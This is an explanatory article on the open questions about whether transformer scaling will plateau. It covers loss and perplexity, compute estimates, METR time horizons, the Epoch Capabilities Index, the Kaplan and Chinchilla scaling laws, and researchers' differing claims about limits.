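# Will transformer scaling plateau? The open scientific questions about its ultimate limits

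## Transformers, training and loss

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by letting each position draw on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Transformers underlie today's leading AI systems, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have improved them largely by scaling them up, with more adjustable numbers, more training text and more computation. So far the gains have been regular enough to fit simple formulas. Nobody knows whether the gains have a limit, where it would lie, or whether it would come from the transformer's design, the data or the training method.

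### Tokens, attention and parameters

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its collection of web pages averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

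Until 2017 the usual tool for this was the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The summary tends to lose what came early in the text. Recurrent networks are also slow, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, because each step needs the result of the one before it, so engineers cannot spread the work on a long text over many processors. Some recurrent networks already used attention as an aid to memory, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention but removed the recurrence.

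For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query with the key of each token it is allowed to use, and a larger product means a better match. A function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. In "Maria took the cake out of the oven and ate it", a trained network can give "cake" most of the weight when it updates "it". A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Attention and this small network together form one layer. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers on the input side and six on the output side of a translation system. Kaplan and colleagues mainly used the output side alone, as have most builders of language models since. After the last layer, another softmax produces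 the next-token probabilities.

A computer can process a whole training text at once because it doesn't have to finish one position before starting the next. But attention compares all pairs of positions, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the network computes its queries, keys and values and everything that follows. Training starts with random parameters. It compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

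### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for how much a training run needs. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens the total is

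C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger of the two translation models that Vaswani and colleagues trained in 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the hypothetical run needs about 50,000 times as much compute. The rule leaves out attention's pairwise comparisons. This omission made little difference for the 1,024-token texts that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, but it makes the rule underestimate the compute for very long inputs.

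### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen. The penalty for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15.

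Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 1.15 gives a perplexity of e^1.15 ≈ 3.2, so on average the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a loss of zero requires certainty about every token and real text is partly unpredictable.

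OpenAI tracks its models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss. On its main evaluation set, the company's own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In natural logarithms, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. The gap is numerically small, but most people who used both models would not call the difference trivial.

Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Code is more predictable than prose, and a different vocabulary changes the loss per token. OpenAI's 0.91 therefore cannot be compared with a loss that another laboratory measured on web pages.

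### Pretraining and what comes after

Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. Loss directly measures progress at this stage.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

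A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. Writing these steps uses reasoning-time compute, which is compute used while the model answers rather than during training. "Reasoning models" write a chain of thought by default. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, lists the first as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 2024.

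OpenAI sees post-training and prompting mostly as ways to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created, though it acknowledges that newer methods blur the line between the stages. It also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability, meaning what a finished system can do on tasks, without lowering perplexity, OpenAI's preferred metric. Because capability can rise while the loss stays the same, the two need separate measures.

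### What a power law looks like

Most of the formulas for loss are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by the same percentage. For example, if the loss starts at 3.00 and the exponent is 0.05, close to what Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. After six tenfold increases, at a million times the starting compute, the loss is 1.50.

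On ordinary graph paper, with the starting budget one centimetre from the left edge, the tenfold budget would be at ten centimetres, and the curve would drop by 0.33 over those nine centimetres. The millionfold budget would be ten kilometres from the edge. The curve would drop by 0.18 over the last nine kilometres, so it would look flat there even though it was still falling.

The same seven points lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes, where each equal step to the right means ten times the compute and each equal step down means the same percentage cut in loss. A curve that looks flat on ordinary axes is therefore no evidence that scaling has stopped working, though a bend on logarithmic axes may be. Even if the line stays straight, halving the loss at this exponent takes a million times the compute.

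If some of the loss is irreducible, the straight line appears only after that part is subtracted, and the size of that part is an estimate. The slope can also differ from one range of scale to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, not as a universal theorem.

### Two measures of capability

The usual way to measure capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores cannot go above 100%, and models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months of publication, so progress on any single benchmark soon appears to stop, even if the models are still improving. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

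The first is the time horizon, which the evaluation non-profit METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The version in use until recently rests on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task against the clock, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and calls the result the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and fell back on an expert's value, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note in their reanalysis. The AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and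 each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The horizon is the length at which p is one half. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the system usually finishes them faster. It has roughly even odds of success across such tasks as a whole, but not on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer without background knowledge of the project, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work.

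The measured horizon also depends heavily on the choice of 50% reliability. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and about 20 minutes at 80%. Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

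The measure gets very noisy at the top of its range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could set an upper bound. METR calls any estimate over 16 hours on that set unreliable. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

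The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and that

score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above scores 73%, two units above 88%, three units above 95%. The gains in score shrink while capability goes up evenly, and this is how the index can keep rising after a benchmark has run out of room. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together; in the original paper there were 1,324 of them, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that never took the same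 test become comparable through the models that took both.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In data from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162. Ratios between scores are meaningless, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C. A ten-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale, but this holds only to the extent that the assumed S-curve does. Ho and colleagues say that using a single number for capability is also a simplification. Their fit underestimated Claude models on a coding benchmark and Gemini models on one that involves images.

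A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the measure used, and so will how a slowdown looks.

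### How the question arose

Researchers had been finding power laws between performance and the amount of training data since at least 2001. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the range of this work. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance, and some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

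"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found no sign that the power-law trend in loss was flattening at the largest scales tested. It noted that the trend "must eventually level off", because language is partly unpredictable and loss therefore cannot reach zero. It roughly estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, though the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. It offered no theory of why loss follows power laws, and noted that without one it was hard to tell when the laws could be trusted.

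## What it would mean for scaling to plateau

Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off, but people who warn that scaling will stop working often don't say which quantity they mean. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying, "There is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". Bengio also called a stall "an unlikely scenario". We can't check either remark against data without knowing whether the wall is in the loss, in what models can do, or in the supply of chips and money.

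### Six claims that share a word

At least six claims go by the name of plateau, and some of them can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diminishing returns: each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before | A power law fits the losses | Doubling after doubling lowers the loss by the same amount or more |
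| Broken curve: the loss stops following its fitted formula | Well-tuned larger runs of the same recipe keep landing above the predicted loss | Runs far beyond the fitted range land on the prediction |
| Floor: the loss nears its irreducible part | Very different models converge on one loss, which matches an independent estimate of how unpredictable the text is | Any model reaches a clearly lower loss on the same text |
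| Capability plateau: ability stops rising although the loss still falls | With equal post-training, models with clearly lower loss do no better on broad tests that still have room at the top | Ability keeps rising as the loss falls |
| Input plateau: data, power or money run out | Developers stop enlarging their runs although the formula still predicts a gain | Runs keep growing at the old pace |
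| Architecture limit: some tasks stay out of reach of a transformer of any size | A mathematical proof, or, more weakly, failure at every size tried on a task that another design learns from the same data | One transformer does the task reliably |

Every power law implies diminishing returns to scale, so a headline announcing them describes expected behavior. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.05, the first doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 0.10, and a doubling that starts from a million times as much compute lowers it by about 0.05. Whether the later 0.05 is worth less than the earlier 0.10 is a separate question about capability.

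It is hard to establish that a scaling curve has broken. The formula describes a fixed recipe, meaning one network design, one kind of data and one training method. Changing any of these moves the model onto a different curve, so a disappointing model from a new recipe can't show that the old curve broke. A large run with badly chosen settings will also have a higher loss than the formula predicts. And if the formula includes an irreducible loss, the raw loss should flatten as it approaches that value, so flattening at the predicted rate is consistent with the formula.

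A model that reached the floor would predict text as well as anything can, which would be closer to a triumph than a failure. Patel (2023) guessed in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and sceptic, that such a model could automate most cognitive labour. Premature claims that a model has reached the floor are easy to refute, because a later model can score lower. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's internal code, but a later model scored below 0.8, so 0.91 was not the floor.

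Some apparent plateaus in capability have also been false alarms. In 2023, Patel's sceptic pointed out that Google's Gemini Ultra had used an estimated five times GPT-4's compute but scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. The two models differed in their companies' methods as well as in compute, and the believer answered that Google had probably not caught up with OpenAI's methods. That answer has held up better, since newer models score far above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

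A sounder test would compare new models with a forecast of their capability. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides a basis for such forecasts. It reports that when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute. A series of models falling below such a curve would be much better evidence of a plateau than one disappointing release.

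The opposite pattern, in which capability rises while the loss barely changes, has already occurred. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so someone watching only the loss would have seen a plateau while the models were improving rapidly. The loss began to fall again from GPT-5.3 on.

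In an input plateau, developers stop scaling up even though the scaling curves still hold and further scaling would still bring gains. The best-known example is running out of good training text.

An architecture limit is hard to establish because it applies to transformers "of any size", and nobody can try every size. Anyone claiming such a limit also has to specify whether the model may write out a chain of thought or use other software. A transformer that can't reliably multiply long numbers in a single pass may do it easily with a calculator, in which case the limit would be real but have little practical importance.

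### Whether scaling alone is enough

A seventh claim, that scaling alone will not produce human-level AI, is often mistaken for one of these six. Patel's sceptic compared the effort to adding jet fuel to an aeroplane in the hope of reaching the moon. Every scaling law could hold, and capability could rise for decades, without AI ever matching a person. Scaling could also plateau only after AI had passed human level. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers on this seventh claim, but people often cite the result as a forecast of a plateau.

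The word "alone" is as much of a problem here as "human-level". *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) notes that around the release of GPT-4 some researchers felt that something more was needed, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. A believer in scaling can count those as more scaling, with compute used in new places, while a sceptic can count them as the missing ideas. No result will settle their disagreement unless they agree beforehand on what the current recipe includes.

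### Who claims what

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has made several of these claims at different times. He told Reuters in 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to the think tank CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. He told Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that pretraining would run out of data, which is an input plateau. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but immediately added that they would keep improving.

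Those last two statements are hard to combine. Patel asked what stalling would look like, and Sutskever described companies with similar products, possibly "stupendous revenue", and perhaps no profits. This forecast is more about competition than about models. Three days after the interview appeared, he corrected the impression it had left. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his view that current methods would keep improving and not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He was making the seventh claim without predicting a capability plateau.

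Sutskever's argument starts from how little data people need to learn. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but it can hardly explain mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning than today's models. He allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from scale.

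Sutskever still supports using more compute, but he wants to scale a different recipe. SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) announces a tenfold increase in SSI's compute and includes his latest statement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up".

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his company AMI, also makes the seventh claim, but for a different reason. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he grants that large language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well. But he argues that a small child learns more about how the world works just by looking around than a chatbot can by reading the whole internet. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI publication Transformer, explains that his preferred design,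 JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next and ignores details such as individual words or pixels. His objection is to what networks learn to predict and the data they learn from, and it doesn't prove that attention has a limit.

In September 2026 LeCun told an audience in Paris that language models are "very limited in their capabilities" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports in French. That description is hard to reconcile with the groundbreaking mathematics OpenAI's models have produced this year. His point about the physical world still stands, because proving theorems doesn't test it.

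The position of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’* (2026) names him and LeCun as leaders of a group who think the scaling laws are "broken", though that is the newspaper's word and not a quotation from Sutton. He also wrote the "Bitter Lesson", which Transformer summarizes as the rule that general, brute-force computation usually works better than recreating human thinking by hand. The two positions are consistent if he doubts language models and not computation. He could expect the method that uses the most compute to win and still think that predicting human text is the wrong use of that compute, even if language models keep improving with scale as the scaling laws predict.

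Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere and now heads Adaption Labs, told The Indian Express that "Scaling laws are broken now" and that "the transformer architecture is dead". Taken literally, she is claiming both that the scaling curve has broken and that the architecture has reached its limit. The interviewer then mentioned that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said pretraining still brings gains. Hooker disagreed, but her reason was that nobody was going to quadruple the size of their model in the next year, "even if you’re still seeing some gains".

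That reason supports an input plateau. Amodei was talking about what a larger run would achieve, and Hooker about whether anyone would pay for one, so they could both be right. They agree on reinforcement learning, where Hooker sees high returns for much less compute. Her stronger claim, that transformers "can’t be scaled anymore while getting gains", has not held up well. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so we don't know how much of the drop came from larger ones.

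Amodei has denied an input plateau for years. In 2023 he told Patel that he guessed data "will not be a blocker". He has also extrapolated capability directly. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you would think "we’ll get there by 2026 or 2027". This extrapolation rests on the capability trend alone, and no scaling law for loss supports it. By September 2026 he was calling for the leading laboratories to slow down for fear of losing control of their systems, and LeCun attacked that call in Paris. The two men contradict each other on whether language models lead to human-level AI.

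Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling. A laboratory would presumably put less effort into scaling if it expected the gains to end soon, and more if it thought scaling was sufficient. The split he describes is consistent with expecting further gains but doubting that they will be enough.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the most specific forecast in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He accepts that the loss has a floor, that nobody knows where it is, and that progress on the loss will slow near it. But he expects smaller gains there to bring larger leaps in intelligence. So he predicts that the loss will eventually plateau but denies that capabilities must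 plateau with it. This last claim is a conjecture, since nobody has located the floor and so nobody can yet compare gains near it with gains far from it.

Pachocki and Sutskever do not necessarily disagree, because Pachocki measures how well a finished model predicts, while Sutskever asks how much experience it needed to get there. New models could set a record for low loss every year and still learn very inefficiently from their training data.

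### Clock speeds and airliners

Processor clock speeds, which set how many steps a chip takes per second, rose for decades and then leveled off in the 2000s. Airliner speeds stopped rising in the 1970s, and in both cases the plateau was not visible in the earlier trend.

The reasons were mostly economic. Chip makers decided that faster clocks cost too much and were largely pointless, because the processor no longer limited the performance of most computers. Airlines preferred to save fuel rather than fly faster. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but airliners cruise well below the speed of sound, so the ban isn't what limits their speed.

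Both cases belong with input plateaus, although nothing ran out, because the next step stopped being worth its price. One test for such a case is whether a buyer with enough money could still have had the improvement. Aircraft buyers clearly could have, since military jets fly much faster than airliners. The answer is less clear for chips, because heat rises steeply with clock speed and buyers would soon have met a physical limit too.

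Computers kept getting faster afterwards because manufacturers put several processor cores on one chip, but crossing the Atlantic still takes about as long as it did fifty years ago. An input plateau becomes a capability plateau only if there is no other way to get the same improvement.

In 2024 it looked as if language models might stop getting bigger, much as processor clock speeds had stopped rising. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and was at least as capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was better. Customers wanted cheap models, and the biggest model in a family was no longer the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the slower growth of pretraining to the supply of chips and to cheaper gains elsewhere, and argued that the race was not over. The renewed fall in OpenAI's loss supports that reading. A plateau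 with economic causes can end when chips get cheaper or customers want more, but one caused by a limit of the architecture would remain.

The analogy does expose a gap in the usual argument for optimism. A plot of loss against compute doesn't include the price of compute, so even a straight line can't show whether anyone will pay for the next tenfold increase.

### Small models that beat large ones

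Hooker's main argument, in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, is that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her best-known evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters (Dubach 2026, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). To check whether these were isolated cases, Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found the same trend.

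The trend is real, but comparing models by parameter count exaggerates it. Llama 3's developers used about 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while Falcon's used about 3.5 trillion, or about 19 per parameter. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon therefore had more than 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Part of the apparent evidence against scaling reflects a shift from scaling parameters to scaling data.

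Llama 3 overcame a fivefold disadvantage in compute with a better recipe, but that doesn't show that scaling is reaching a plateau. Scaling laws compare runs of one recipe at different sizes, while Hooker's pairs compare an old recipe with a new one. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model is better than the 8-billion one. If each year's recipe has a lower loss curve, small new models will keep beating large old ones even if loss keeps falling with scale for every recipe. A forecast from the old curve would then be too pessimistic, whereas a plateau would make it too optimistic.

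Data from the AI company Magic show both effects. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports four runs of a single recipe, at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Loss fell with each increase in compute, from 0.890 to 0.770, 0.647 and then 0.587 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Magic also estimates that its recipe needs 15 times less compute than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the same loss, and 127 times less than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

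These figures only partly answer Hooker because they cover just reasoning on mathematics problems, and a recipe that favours mathematics would look better here than elsewhere. The last tenfold increase also lowered the loss by 0.060, about half as much as each of the previous two. The loss may be approaching a floor, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but four points are too few to tell.

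Hooker's evidence does refute the belief that one can infer a model's ability from its size. This matters for regulation, the subject of Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute will miss a newer model that has the same ability but was trained with less.

To test whether the upsets are evidence of a plateau, someone would have to train models with both the old and new recipes at several sizes and compare how quickly their results improve with scale. If the new recipe's lead shrank as the runs grew, its advantage would be largely limited to small scale. If the lead held or widened, better recipes would make large runs more worthwhile.

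## Scaling laws and how far they can be extrapolated

To compare recipes in this way, someone has to fit a curve to each one, and forecasting means trusting the curve beyond its last point. The usual argument for doing so is that the law has held so far and will therefore hold further. It needs four premises:

1. With a fixed recipe, the loss has followed a simple formula over the whole range tested.
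2. The test runs determine the constants in the formula well enough for a forecast.
3. Whatever makes the loss follow the formula inside that range also works outside it.
4. Developers can keep supplying what the recipe needs, including fresh text.

If all four conditions hold, a larger run will reach the loss the formula predicts. There is plenty of evidence that the formula has held so far, although the trend Kaplan and colleagues reported for dataset size covered only a little over two orders of magnitude. The supply of text and hardware is separate from the law itself. The constants and the mechanism are less certain than the smooth published curves suggest.

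### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for each input, for the case where that input alone limits the model:

- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- Data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- Compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, and N, D and C are defined as before, except that C is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The exponents matter most. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. None of the three laws includes a nonzero minimum loss, so taken literally, each eventually predicts a loss near zero.

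These fits led to the advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

Increasing the data that slowly leads to a contradiction. Under the data law, the loss could then fall only about as fast as C^−0.03, but the compute law has it falling as C^−0.05, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data allow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, which is the source of their trillion-parameter estimate. They conjectured that a transformer at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text.

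The two laws cross at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the loss in Magic's runs was still falling at 10²⁴. This alone doesn't refute the conjecture, because the estimate of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten. But the contradiction between the laws depends on the advice about how much data to use. If data grew with the square root of compute, the data law would let the loss fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law requires, and the crossing would occur at much higher compute. The apparent limit of transformers was therefore probably a side effect of planning to train them on too little text.

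### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that data should indeed grow with the square root of compute. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

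E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained transformer of limited size predicts text less well than an ideal model would. The term B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the parameter term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%.

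An exponent of 0.34 does not by itself show better scaling than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, because the 0.076 applies to the whole loss and the 0.34 only to one part of the loss above the floor. When Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six published models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

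Hoffmann and colleagues also worked out the best model size without using the formula. They trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, models of an intermediate size did better than small models trained for a long time or large ones trained briefly. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

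Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on a much larger budget. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost everything, including a broad exam-style benchmark, where it scored 67.6% against 60.0%. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the fixed-budget runs, so this was a real extrapolation, and it correctly predicted which model would be better. But the comparison did not test whether the loss would land on the curve, and they had no runs of intermediate size to check.

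### Why the advice on model size differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments made during training. Developers normally reduce it gradually, on a schedule that ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their runs and took the results for shorter training from partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to stop there. This distortion was greatest for small compute budgets, where it made the best model size look too small, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

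Kaplan and colleagues' models were also generally smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million.

A third difference is what counts as a parameter. In Kaplan and colleagues' work, N excludes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. By their formula, 12 × layers × width², a network with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters in its layers, but its embeddings for 50,257 tokens add another 26 million. Excluding embeddings therefore reduces N by a much larger fraction in small models than in models of Chinchilla's size, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

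Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement using transformers with only two layers, without changing the learning-rate schedule. When they included embedding parameters in the model size, the best size and the best amount of data grew at almost the same rate with compute, C. When they excluded them, the best size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' C^0.73. It is still unclear how much each cause contributed in the original experiments, and the schedule may matter more in deeper models.

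Both groups had fitted smooth curves to careful measurements, but developers who followed the first set of curves built models about four times too large for their budgets.

### Two fits and two floors

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants also had a problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula to 240 of the runs, which they reconstructed from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure because they didn't have the original data. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

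Chinchilla's size and training data can serve as a test case. With the published constants, the parameter term is

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083

and the data term is

410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163.

Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. The table compares this with the losses given by the refit and by the more precise constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the original paper's source file (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849). The last two rows show what happens if parameters and tokens grow by the same factor.

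| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
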